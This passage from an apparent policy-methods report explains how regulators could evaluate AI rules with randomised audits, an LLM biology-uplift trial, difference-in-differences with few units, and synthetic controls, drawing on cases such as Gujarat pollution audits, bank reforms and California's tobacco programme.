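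However, the new system may have spilled over to the control group. Late in the second year the researchers began backchecks at control plants too, and auditors who had recently been backchecked at one control plant became more accurate at their others. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors realised that someone might check them there as well. A spillover like this makes the new system look less effective than it is, because the control group improves too.

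Even 473 plants were too few to test each part of the reform separately. Duflo and colleagues can't tell from the lottery alone how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fee, the backchecks or the bonus. But reported pollution at the treatment plants jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered. A regulator with six developers could probably learn, at best, the combined effect of a whole package.

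For AI, she could divide each developer's audit into ten parts, such as model testing, information security and the company's internal use of its models, giving 60 parts across the six developers. A central fund would appoint and pay the auditors for a random half of the parts, and the developers would do so for the rest. A second team would recheck some parts from each half without notice, and the regulator would compare how many faults the two sets of auditors had missed or left out. Because of the design effect, the 60 parts would provide less information than 60 independent observations. The experiment would also work only if auditors behaved differently under the two arrangements, which is doubtful if they expect a recheck everywhere.

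This would test a reform that already has support. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But Gujarat had two advantages. The first was that engineers can measure smoke with standard instruments, whereas two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. The second was that the pollution regulator had real power over the plants, which matters because more honest audits will do little if nobody acts on them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

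The Gujarat researchers also randomised how often the regulator itself inspected plants. A summary of their research grant on the database Grantome describes the gain in compliance as modest and costly, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. This is only a summary, but it suggests that a state with a fixed budget should look at who pays its AI auditors before it doubles their visits. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

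As of October 2026, no published trial or detailed proposal appears to randomise AI audits, disclosures or reporting duties. But Brundage and colleagues recommend early pilots of the most demanding kinds of audit, and a lottery could decide where they begin.

### A trial of one link, with 153 novices

Experiments can also test a single step in the argument for a rule. Many proposed safeguards aim to stop language models from helping people make biological weapons. One step in the argument for these safeguards is the assumption that a model's help lets a novice do laboratory work she couldn't do without it. The units in a test of that step are people, so researchers can recruit far more of them than there are developers.

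In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

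Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few for a regulator to conclude that safeguards are unnecessary. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

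The trial's other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the results as a whole fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

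The trial is evidence against the strongest claim about these models, that they could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on written tests alone. The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

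The trial ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it didn't test a safeguard. The difference between the groups estimates how much help perfect filters would have taken away from these participants on these tasks. To measure the effect of real filters, researchers would need a third group that used the same models with the filters on.

The result also does not apply to later models or more capable users. The newest models in the trial date from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models, specialised tools and people's skill at using them all improve. The trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A regulator who wants to base rules on such evidence will have to pay for new trials regularly, and each will still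 cover models that are some months old.

### From a team to the whole company

The main objection to experiments inside a company is that the regulator cares about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess a developer as a whole, because risk comes from how models, hardware and management interact. They call judging the organisation by one component an "abstraction error". A model can also cause harm inside the company without being released, and a lottery among releases would miss that harm.

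Comparing teams within a company can overstate or understate an intervention's effect on the company as a whole. Suppose a developer has 20 teams with 5 serious faults each, and auditors visit 10 of the teams. If managers respond by moving risky work to the other teams, the audited teams might end up with 4 faults each and the unaudited ones with 6. Audits would seem to prevent two faults per team, although the company would still have 100 in total. If managers instead applied the auditors' advice everywhere, all 20 teams might fall to 3 faults each. The comparison would then show no effect, although the company's total would have dropped to 60.

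This kind of copying happened in the Indian textile firms. Some treatment firms owned other plants that received no consulting, and the owners introduced the new practices there themselves. Use of the 38 practices at those plants rose by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 12 at the control plants. Bloom and colleagues never put treatment and control plants in the same firm, so the copying didn't bias their comparison. If they had randomised plants within each firm, they would have underestimated what the consultants achieved.

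An audit of a whole company depends on steps that smaller experiments can test. If outside reviewers examine a random half of a developer's releases and find nothing that its own staff had missed, a company-wide audit by the same reviewers is unlikely to find much either. The audit might still help by making directors nervous, but that is a weaker argument for it than the one most legislators have in mind. If the reviewers do find faults that the staff missed, the result is less conclusive, because reviewers who are excellent at finding faults in a model may have no influence over whether the company releases it.

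Some decisions can't be randomised within a company because they are made once for the whole company, such as a board's decision on whether to halt the training of a particular model. For other decisions, the regulator can record the company's total faults alongside the team results, which would show whether managers had just moved risk from one team to another. But each developer has only one total, so a claim about the effect on whole companies again rests on six units.

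## Before-and-after comparisons of regulated and unregulated actors

Legislators almost never choose at random which actors a rule will cover. But they often regulate some actors and not others, so an evaluator can compare how much each group changed after the rule began. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It subtracts the change in the unregulated (control) group from the change in the regulated (treated) group.

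### Four numbers and an assumption

Suppose A, B and C, three of the six invented developers, volunteer for audits from the start of 2028. That year they average 2 incidents, compared with 8 at D, E and F, as in the original example. The evaluator also has the averages for 2027, when none of the six was audited.

| | 2027 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (audited from 2028) | 5 | 2 | −3 |
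| D, E and F (never audited) | 10 | 8 | −2 |

If she compares the two groups only in 2028, the difference is −6, but most of that is because A, B and C were already safer. If she compares A, B and C only with their own past, she gets −3, but this credits audits with whatever made the whole industry safer that year. Difference-in-differences gives −3 − (−2) = −1, which is the true effect on the treated in this example.

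The subtraction works if each group's average is the sum of its own level (μ), a change between the two years that all developers share (λ), and the effect of audits (τ). The average for A, B and C then changes by λ + τ, and the average for D, E and F changes by λ. Taking each group's change removes μ, and subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes λ and leaves τ.

The evaluator has to assume that, without audits, incidents at A, B and C would also have fallen by 2, from 5 to 3. She can't test this *parallel trends* assumption, because the audits did happen and the 3 was never observed. She can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but with only three developers in each group, ordinary noise can hide a difference in trends as large as the effect she is looking for.

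Parallel trends can fail if A, B and C volunteered because 2027 had been an unusually bad year for them, since their numbers would probably have improved anyway. The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in incidents or percentages. A fall from 10 to 8 is a fall of two incidents, or 20%. If A, B and C would also have fallen by 20% without audits, they would have gone from 5 to 4, and the estimated effect would be −2 instead of −1. The evaluator can't tell from the four numbers which version is right.

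### Why the usual standard errors fail

Even if trends are parallel on average, each developer has good and bad years by chance. Researchers summarise this uncertainty with a *standard error*, an estimate of how far chance alone typically moves the result. In difference-in-differences, they usually *cluster* the standard error by unit to allow for the similarity between measurements of the same developer. Clustering is good practice with many treated units, but with few it produces badly wrong standard errors.

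Alvarez and colleagues simulated a plain comparison of averages with a single treated unit and got false positives 84% of the time instead of 5%. Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem, because when all treated units start treatment at the same time, clustering by unit gives practically the same result as calculating one change per unit and comparing the averages of those changes.

The 84% follows from the variance of the estimate. With N₁ treated and N₀ control units, this variance is σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the chance component in each group. Suppose the chance component of each developer's change in incidents has a standard deviation of 2. With one treated and 100 control units, the true standard error is √(4/1 + 4/100), or about 2.0.

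The usual formula estimates σ₁ from how much the treated units differ from their own average. A single unit equals its own average, so the formula sets σ₁ to zero, leaving only the second term. The reported standard error is then √(4/100), or 0.2, a tenth of the true value. Any estimate beyond about 0.4 incidents counts as significant, and chance alone produces one that large about 84% of the time.

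The false alarm rate in the simulation fell slowly as the number of treated units grew, from 35% with two to 22% with three, 16% with four and 15% with five. The rate could be higher with real data, because the simulated data followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, which is unusually favorable. Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers with one treated unit not to report clustered standard errors.

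The problem with the standard error comes from having few treated units, not from their small share of the sample. It arises with five treated companies out of ten thousand but not with five hundred. An evaluator of frontier AI rules therefore can't fix it by adding more small companies to the control group.

### Repairs and what they cost

If an evaluator can't estimate the size of chance fluctuations from the treated units, they can use the control units instead, as the economists Conley and Taber proposed in 2011. Suppose a state audits one AI company out of 41, and its incidents fall by 5 more than the average of the other 40. The evaluator calculates how much the change in incidents at each of those 40 differed from their average change over the same period. If only one differed by 5 or more in either direction, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025.

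The method is useful for company data because incidents in one month often resemble those of the month before, which complicates most tests. Conley and Taber reduce each company's record to a single change, so the pattern over time no longer matters. But the evaluator has to assume that the audited company's chance fluctuations follow the same distribution as the other companies', and she needs many unaudited companies to estimate that distribution. She also has to assume that the audit's effect doesn't vary by chance, because data from unaudited companies can't show how it varies.

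With few controls, the evaluator can use a slightly modified version of the method that Alvarez and colleagues recommend, which amounts to a *placebo test*. She treats each of the N₀ rivals in turn as if it were the audited company and calculates the "effect" each time. The p-value is the share of all N₀ + 1 results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one, so it can't fall below 1/(N₀ + 1).

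With one audited developer and five rivals, this floor is 1/6, or 0.17, however large the effect. The evaluator needs at least 20 rivals to get below 0.05. Ball and Ramakrishnan's higher figure for US frontier firms was ten, which leaves nine rivals and a floor of 0.10. The arithmetic resembles that of the lottery among six developers, but the justification is weaker. Without a lottery to give every developer the same chance of an audit, the evaluator has to assume that the developers' fluctuations are interchangeable.

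That assumption is least plausible when companies differ in size. A rate such as incidents per million users fluctuates more at a start-up than at Google because it is calculated from fewer users. Conley and Taber's method therefore gives too many false alarms when the treated unit is small and too few when it is large. Ferman and Pinto proposed a correction in 2019. They show that for averages over Z people, the variance of the fluctuation often has the form A + B/Z. The evaluator estimates A and B from the control units and rescales their fluctuations to match the size of the treated unit.

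Suppose she estimates A = 1 and B = 30, with Z in millions of users. A rival with 10 million users then has a variance of 1 + 30/10 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An audited start-up with 2 million users has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, so she should double the rival's fluctuation before comparing it with the start-up's. This correction needs many controls, because she has to estimate how noise depends on size. With five rivals, she would be estimating A and B from only five points, and if the audited developer is the largest in the industry, she would also be extrapolating to a size beyond any of theirs.

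A test based on *sign changes* relies on the treated units instead. The evaluator calculates each treated unit's effect against the average control. If audits do nothing, and chance is as likely to push a developer's outcome up as down by a given amount, each effect could just as well have had the opposite sign. She recalculates the average effect for every possible combination of signs and checks how often it is at least as far from zero as the real one.

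With five treated developers, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The real pattern and its mirror image are equally far from zero, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. With six developers, it is 2/64, or 0.031, so a result can be significant at the 5% level only if there are at least six. If there are exactly six, they must all move in the same direction, because a single exception raises the p-value above 0.05.

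This test works even when some developers' records fluctuate more than others'. But it assumes that the expected effect is the same at each developer and that their fluctuations are independent. A new training method that spreads through the industry would violate independence because it could improve all six records at once. The test also needs many controls to establish what would have happened without the intervention. A law that covers all six frontier developers provides the minimum number of treated units the test requires, but leaves no frontier developer as a control.

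| Method | What it uses to judge chance | Result with six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and Taber | Changes at untreated units, assumed equally noisy | With one treated, p is at least 0.17 |
| Ferman and Pinto | The same changes, rescaled for size | Five points to estimate how noise depends on size |
| Sign changes | Effects at each treated unit, assumed symmetric | Needs all six treated, so no controls remain |

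Other methods use a long record of the treated unit's own past, or compare the unit with a weighted mix of controls. An evaluator who would rather not choose among assumptions can report how much her result depends on one of them. Hagemann's test for a single treated cluster requires an upper limit on how much noisier that cluster is than the controls. Alvarez and colleagues point out that she can also run this test in reverse to find the limit at which her result stops being significant. She could then report, for example, that the result is significant unless the audited developer's record is more than twice as noisy as its rivals', and readers could judge for themselves whether that is likely. The method needs many observations within each developer, and it still depends on an assumption about relative noise.

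### AI laws with different start dates

Evaluators who lack a control group often compare jurisdictions that adopt a rule at different times. If one state starts in 2026 and another in 2028, the second serves as a control for the first until 2028. AI law seems at first to suit this method, because the EU's code, California's reporting duties, New York's registration and Illinois's audits start in four separate years, from 2025 to 2028.

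But while these dates differ between laws, each duty begins on the same day for nearly all the developers an evaluator would want to compare.

In the notation of the four-number example, every developer's incident count then changes by λ + τ. If incidents fall by 2 at every developer in 2028, the Illinois audits may have done nothing, and incidents would have fallen by 2 anyway (λ = −2, τ = 0). Or the audits may have prevented three incidents per developer in a year when incidents would otherwise have risen by 1 (λ = +1, τ = −3). Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more developers or more exact incident counts won't separate them, because no developer's count reflects λ alone.

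States can't serve as the units of comparison for most of what frontier laws regulate, because a developer that tests a model more thoroughly to comply with California's law releases the same model in Texas. Comparing states is more promising for duties that a developer can limit to one state, such as blocking a feature for users there.

Because the EU code is voluntary, an evaluator could compare Meta, which refused to sign, with five signatories. But with one control and five treated units, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/6, the same as with one treated unit and five controls. The developers also chose whether to sign, which could bias the comparison.

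Even when audits really do start at different times, comparing the actors can mislead. Suppose audits start at A in 2028 and prevent one incident that year and three the next. At B they start in 2029 and prevent one incident that year. Between 2028 and 2029, B's incidents fall by 1 and A's by 2. If an evaluator uses A as the control for B, audits appear to add an incident at B, although they helped both. The standard regression for such data includes comparisons like this in its overall estimate.

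Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, avoid this by estimating the effect separately for each treated unit and period, using only never-treated units for comparison. They then average these effects and assess the result with Conley and Taber's or Ferman and Pinto's method. This works when a handful of the fifty states are treated, but not for frontier developers, because AI laws may have reached every one in the United States by 2028.

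### State laws on AI in election campaigns

State-by-state comparisons work better for laws that regulate people who use AI. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require a label on it. Political candidates run in one state, so candidates elsewhere can serve as controls. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, identified 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They used AI detectors on text and images from the candidates' websites, emails and posts on X, and scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content detected) to 1 (all content detected as AI-generated).

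The study shows why the choice of comparison matters. The average score of candidates for the House of Representatives rose from 0.015 in 2023 to 0.062 in 2024 and 0.135 in 2025, so an evaluator who looked only at a state before and after its law would probably have concluded that the law encouraged AI content. In a regression that mostly compared candidates across states, scores were also slightly higher under the laws, by 0.003 where a state required labels and by 0.009 where it prohibited deceptive content.

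Gueorguieva and colleagues then compared changes within states, which removes lasting differences between states. For all offices together, the estimated effect was −0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. They report this as no overall association. But the average State House candidate scored only 0.057 in 2024, so the interval is consistent with the laws having eliminated nearly all detectable AI content or having increased it by 40%. The estimate is this imprecise even though the study covered thousands of candidates, so neither opponents nor supporters of the laws should treat it as evidence that the laws had no effect.

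The study clusters its standard errors by state, which is the right level because everyone running in a state faces the same law. The reliability of those errors therefore depends little on the number of candidates and mostly on the number of states whose legal status changed during the study. There were 14 such states, well above the handful at which clustered errors are least reliable.

Federal candidates' scores, by contrast, were 0.035 lower under a state law, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005. Gueorguieva and colleagues call this difference modest, although it is more than half of the average House score in 2024. They caution that it isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

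This comparison also calls for caution because a state contributes to it only if it had federal candidates both before and after its law began, and almost all the federal candidates in the study ran in November 2024. The only others were 6 House candidates in 2023 and 12 in 2025, all in special elections.

The special elections of 2023 took place in Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia. According to the study's list of laws, only Utah passed one between its special election and November 2024. None of the states with House special elections in 2025 (Arizona, Florida, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia) changed status after November 2024. The federal estimate therefore seems to depend on one state's change in status. Clustered standard errors are least reliable when only one state changes. A placebo test that used Rhode Island and Virginia as the controls couldn't give a p-value below 1/3.

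One robustness check fits this interpretation. Coding the laws from a separate field in the data nearly doubled the estimate to −0.063 and narrowed the interval to between −0.073 and −0.052. With so few federal candidates outside 2024, the narrow interval is more likely due to a standard error that is too small than to a very precise result.

The outcome also differs from what the laws regulate. Most of the laws target deceptive content, but the score counts any detectable AI text or image, including a harmless biography polished by a chatbot. Because the study didn't analyse video, a law could stop every fake video of an opponent without changing the score. Evaluators of AI developers could make the same mistake if they chose an outcome because it was easy to collect for every company.

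### Companies near a threshold

When a law applies only above a numerical threshold, an evaluator can also use a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares units just above the cut-off with units just below it. If a company with revenue of $510 million must have an audit and one with $490 million need not, the audit is probably the main difference between them. The two companies need to be alike apart from the rule, but they don't need to follow parallel trends.

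The design needs many units close to the line, and frontier AI has very few. The heaviest state duties apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. CSIS counts about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but a model at the bottom of that range used a tenth of the compute of one at the threshold, and several of the models may come from the same company. If the evaluator found four companies near the line, two on each side, there would be six ways to choose the two that the law covers, so her smallest one-sided p-value would again be 1/6.

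Companies can also choose which side of the threshold to be on. A developer planning a training run slightly above 10²⁶ operations can shrink it to avoid an audit. The developers just below the threshold would then include those most anxious to avoid audits, and the comparison would reflect that anxiety as well as the effect of the audits.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to companies near the threshold. Legislators care most about the largest developers, and an audit might affect them differently because they have far more staff and more at stake.

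### Rules for thirty global banks

Bank regulators have already evaluated rules for a small group of large, dissimilar companies. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments rescued banks whose collapse would have damaged the whole economy. A bank that expects a rescue can borrow cheaply and has less reason to avoid risk, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, has published a yearly list of global banks whose collapse would do such damage since 2011, and the list has stayed at around 30 banks.

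These banks have to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They must also issue debt that can absorb losses and face closer supervision. Governments also created *resolution* regimes, which are legal procedures for dealing with a failing bank so that its shareholders and creditors pay instead of taxpayers. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) examined whether these reforms had worked.

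The evaluation's main method for studying the banks' behaviour was difference-in-differences, with 2012 as the start of the post-reform period. The evaluators divided banks into four groups: the global banks on the list, banks that national authorities had designated as important at home, banks subject to only some of the requirements, and a control group. A separate group for partly regulated actors would also be useful in AI, where a developer might be subject to a reporting law in one state and no other rules. Counting such developers as controls would make a rule look weaker than it is.

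Capital was the clearest success. All four groups had risk-weighted capital ratios of around 12% in 2011. By 2018 the ratio had risen to around 16% in the three groups with special requirements, a larger increase than in the control group. One standard measure of default risk fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at the global banks and stayed at about 0.9% in the control group. Subtracting the control group's change from the global banks' change gives a difference-in-differences of −0.3 percentage points.

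Both changes went in the direction regulators wanted, but the differences between groups were mostly not statistically significant. The Financial Stability Board suggests a likely reason is that new international capital rules and stress tests arrived at the same time and applied to other banks as well, so the control group was improving too. Its evaluators conclude they can't easily tell whether the reforms left behaviour unchanged or changed it in ways they couldn't detect. They had about five times as many treated units as an evaluator of six AI developers would have.

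More detailed data, on large loans that several banks make together, gave a clearer result. The average credit rating of borrowers fell at both global and other banks until 2012. It then stabilised at the global banks but kept falling at the others, and this divergence was significant. The similar decline before 2012 makes the parallel-trends assumption more believable here, but such loans make up only about 10% of the average global bank's lending.

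#### An index of reform

The evaluators also compared countries, which had introduced resolution regimes at different speeds. They scored each country from 0 (no reform) to 1 (full implementation) on its legal powers and planning, its policies for putting them into practice, and its rules for passing losses to creditors. They could then check whether outcomes changed more where reform had gone further.

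The large banks' advantage in borrowing costs tended to be smaller in jurisdictions with higher scores. The global banks' assets had been growing more alike since the early 2000s, which could make the banks fail together. The evaluators didn't attribute this trend to the reforms, because the banks were less alike in the jurisdictions that, according to the index, had reformed most.

An index like this measures enacted reforms, which governments don't adopt at random. A country with several global banks has more reason to adopt them quickly and probably differs in other ways that affect its banks. An index of national laws would have a more basic weakness for AI, because most of the leading developers are in one country and face much the same laws. A global bank, by contrast, has a home regulator whose regime largely determines how it would fail.

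#### What investors believed

Large banks rarely fail, so the evaluators couldn't rely on counting rescues. They looked at the prices of bank debt, which depend on what investors expect to happen if a bank fails. Investors who believe that the government will pay accept a low interest rate even from a risky bank.

The most persuasive comparisons were between debts of the same bank. Under the new regimes, investors who lend to a bank's parent company should suffer losses before those who lend to its operating subsidiary. The price of insurance against default indicated that investors saw the parent's debt as riskier. Bonds designed to absorb losses also paid more interest than otherwise similar bonds, and the gap was larger at riskier banks. Comparing two debts of one bank removes most differences between banks, so having few units is less of a problem for this kind of evidence.

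Other price evidence was weaker. The large banks' borrowing advantage had fallen since 2012, but only to about its level before the crisis. The evaluators warn against treating the fall as an effect of the reforms, because low interest rates and central banks' emergency policies may have contributed. When investors were eager for risk, the extra interest that weaker banks paid on loss-absorbing bonds disappeared.

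An evaluator of AI rules would have trouble finding an equivalent. The closest might be the liability premium an insurer charges a developer before and after an audit. That would be useful only if the insurer expected to pay for the harm, and few insurers would agree to cover a catastrophe on the scale the state laws address.

#### What the evaluators couldn't attribute

The 2020 report acknowledges that its pre-reform period includes the financial crisis, so almost any later year looks good in comparison. The years before the crisis aren't a sound baseline either, because investors were underestimating risk. Evaluators of AI regulation will have a similar problem if legislators act after a serious accident.

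The evaluators tried to isolate the effect of the resolution regimes, but not the effects of the extra capital or closer supervision. They wanted to compare banks by how tightly the rules constrained them, but banks don't consistently disclose their individual requirements or how far they exceed them. A legislature could easily avoid this problem by requiring each AI developer to publish which duties apply to it, from what date, and which it already met.

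More prominent summaries stated the conclusions more confidently. When the Financial Stability Board (2021) announced the final version, it said that the reforms had made banks more resilient and had benefited society. Its preface says that the reforms reduced moral hazard and systemic risk, but also that the analysis relied on indirect evidence because few banks had gone through resolution. It is reasonable to conclude that banks became safer and that the reforms contributed, but the comparisons between banks don't show how much.

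The members of the working group came from the Board's own member institutions, many of which had helped to design or apply the rules. Six outside academics commented on the methods. When the evaluators asked whether resolution was credible, industry respondents tended to say it was. Academics were more sceptical, especially about a crisis that hit many banks at once.

Credit Suisse, one of the global banks on the list, provided a test in March 2023, when it was close to failure. The Swiss authorities chose to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees, rather than put it through resolution. Holders of one class of its bonds lost their entire investment, so creditors bore some of the cost. But the state still stepped in, even though Switzerland had a developed resolution regime and regulators had spent a decade preparing for the bank's orderly failure.

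## Synthetic controls and long time series for one treated actor

Difference-in-differences compared developers A, B and C with the plain average of D, E and F, which treats those three as equally good comparisons. When a rule applies to only one developer or state, an evaluator can instead use a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of untreated units with weights chosen so that the average matches the treated unit's past. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

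Suppose A had 6 incidents a year before its audits began, while two rivals had 4 and 10. Two thirds of the first rival's count plus one third of the second's also makes 6. The same weighted average of the rivals' later incidents serves as A's counterfactual, and the estimated effect each year is the difference between A's incidents and that average.

With many years and characteristics to match, a computer searches for the control-unit weights wⱼ that minimise the sum of vₘ(X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)² over all characteristics m. X₁ₘ is the treated unit's value for characteristic m, and Xⱼₘ is the value for control unit j. The factor vₘ is larger for characteristics that predict the outcome well, so a mismatch in those counts more.

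### California without its tobacco programme

In November 1988, California voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the programme. They had sales figures for the 19 years before it took effect in 1989. They dropped eleven states that had started similar programmes or sharply raised their own cigarette taxes, which left 38 possible controls.

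The best match was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. The other 33 states got a weight of zero.

| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

From 1989 to 2000, annual cigarette sales in California averaged almost 20 packs per person less than in synthetic California, a drop of about a quarter. By 2000 the gap was 26 packs. The synthetic control estimate for 1997 was 24 packs, while an earlier regression that compared California with the rest of the country gave 14. Abadie and colleagues think the earlier estimate was lower partly because its comparison group included states such as Massachusetts, which had by then passed similar laws.

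Matching on a long record also relaxes the parallel trends assumption. Suppose Californians care more about their health than other Americans, and that this made little difference to smoking in 1970 but a lot by 1990. Cigarette sales in California would then have fallen faster than elsewhere even without the programme, so difference-in-differences would overstate the programme's effect. But a mix of states that tracked California for 19 years probably shares the trait, because otherwise its sales would have diverged from California's as the trait began to matter. A close match over three or four years could easily be luck. Abadie and colleagues show that in a model of this kind the bias becomes small if the record before the programme is long compared with the size of the random shocks.

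The weights depend only on data from before the intervention, so an evaluator of AI audits could publish them before the first audit. Readers would then know that she hadn't chosen the rivals to get the answer she wanted.

Abadie and colleagues then ran a placebo test, building a synthetic control for each of the 38 other states as if it had adopted the programme in 1988. For every state, they divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before. This keeps states that never had a good match from seeming to show a large effect. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. When they kept only the 19 states they could match nearly as well as California, its drop was again the largest, but the p-value rose to 1/20.

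But California was not chosen at random. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, calculated that the result stays significant as long as every state's chance of being the treated one was within a factor of about 1.4 of an equal share. They consider the result robust to moderate bias, but the margin seems thin for a programme that voters chose. A state with a strong anti-smoking movement could easily have been three or four times as likely as the average state to adopt one.

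Lei and Sudijono also propose a finer placebo test that leaves out two units at a time instead of one, which gives many more comparisons. For California, the p-value hardly changes, at 0.024. With six developers, the new test could give p-values below the usual minimum of 1/6, but the proof would then guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/6. In their simulations with 30 states, the actual rate was well below the guaranteed limit, but a regulator with six dissimilar companies could not be sure of the same.

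### West Germany without reunification

The treated unit can also be a whole country. In a draft of *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011) used 30 years of data from before the 1990 reunification to estimate what it cost West Germany. In the version published in 2015, synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. Its GDP per person in the 1980s was within $7 of the real figure.

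The draft estimates an average loss between 1990 and 2003 of about 7% of the 1990 level of GDP per person. By 2003 the synthetic country was 11% richer than the real one. Abadie and colleagues then repeated the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1970 and in 1980, called *placebo dates*, and found no noticeable gap after either. This check is attractive for AI because it needs no extra countries, but it needs a long and fairly quiet record. In the published study, West Germany also had the highest error ratio of the 17 countries. That gives a p-value of 1/17, or 0.059, which is the lowest possible with 17 countries but still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

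Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, found that the study's GDP figures were in current dollars, not in 2002 dollars as the article said. He also objects that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. The draft says that it excluded Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises, and that they would have had zero weight in synthetic West Germany anyway. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the two countries would still have joined the placebo ranking, where a deep crisis could produce a gap as large as West Germany's.

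In their *Erratum* (2025), Abadie and colleagues thanked Francis for finding the wrong label and said that the error affects how to interpret the results but not whether the analysis is valid. In the *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025), they converted every series to 1990 dollars with a single American price index. West Germany still ranks first, but the error ratios are much smaller. The smaller ratios are expected because inflation enlarges later gaps relative to earlier ones.

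However, a single index doesn't change the countries' relative positions within each year, and Francis's most damaging result concerns those positions. Measures of real GDP use the prices of a reference year, and the choice of year affects how rich countries look compared with each other. Francis repeated the study with each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10. Reunification may well have cost West Germany a lot, but the ranking depends too much on the reference year to be strong evidence of that. An evaluator of AI developers would have the same problem if a safety score changed every time someone revised the test.

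### A leader that no average can match

New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of all the states in the California study in every year before 1989, so every average of other states was too low to match it. The mean squared error before the programme was 3,437 for New Hampshire, compared with about 3 for California. Switzerland had the same problem in the German study because it was the richest country in the study for most of the years before 1990. The leading AI developer and the leading state are likely to be in this position too.

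Suppose the leader scores 90 on a safety test and its five rivals score 40, 50, 55, 60 and 75. No weighted average of the rivals can exceed 75, so the best synthetic control puts all its weight on the top rival and still falls 15 points short. A year after auditors visit the leader, it scores 92, while the top rival has risen to 80 without an audit.

| Assumption about the leader without an audit | Its score would have been | Estimated effect |
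|---|---|---|
| It would have scored the same as the top rival | 80 | +12 |
| It would have gained as many points as the top rival | 95 | −3 |
| It would have closed the same share of its distance to 100 | 92 | 0 |

The third line follows because the rival closed a fifth of its gap (5 of 25 missing points), and a fifth of the leader's 10 missing points is 2. The audits look very effective, slightly harmful or useless depending on which assumption is used, and the data can't test the assumptions because no other developer started at 90. An ordinary synthetic control makes the first assumption, which is wrong here because the leader was already 15 points ahead before the audits. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is this poor.

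The developer with the lowest score has the same problem in reverse, so it would be of little use in a placebo ranking. A company can also be average on one measure and extreme on another, such as revenue or computing power, and every characteristic the evaluator adds makes a full match harder to find. Even a treated developer in the middle of the range can be poorly matched. An average of Google and a ten-person start-up may match a mid-sized company's test score but may not respond to events as that company would.

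### Correcting for the distance

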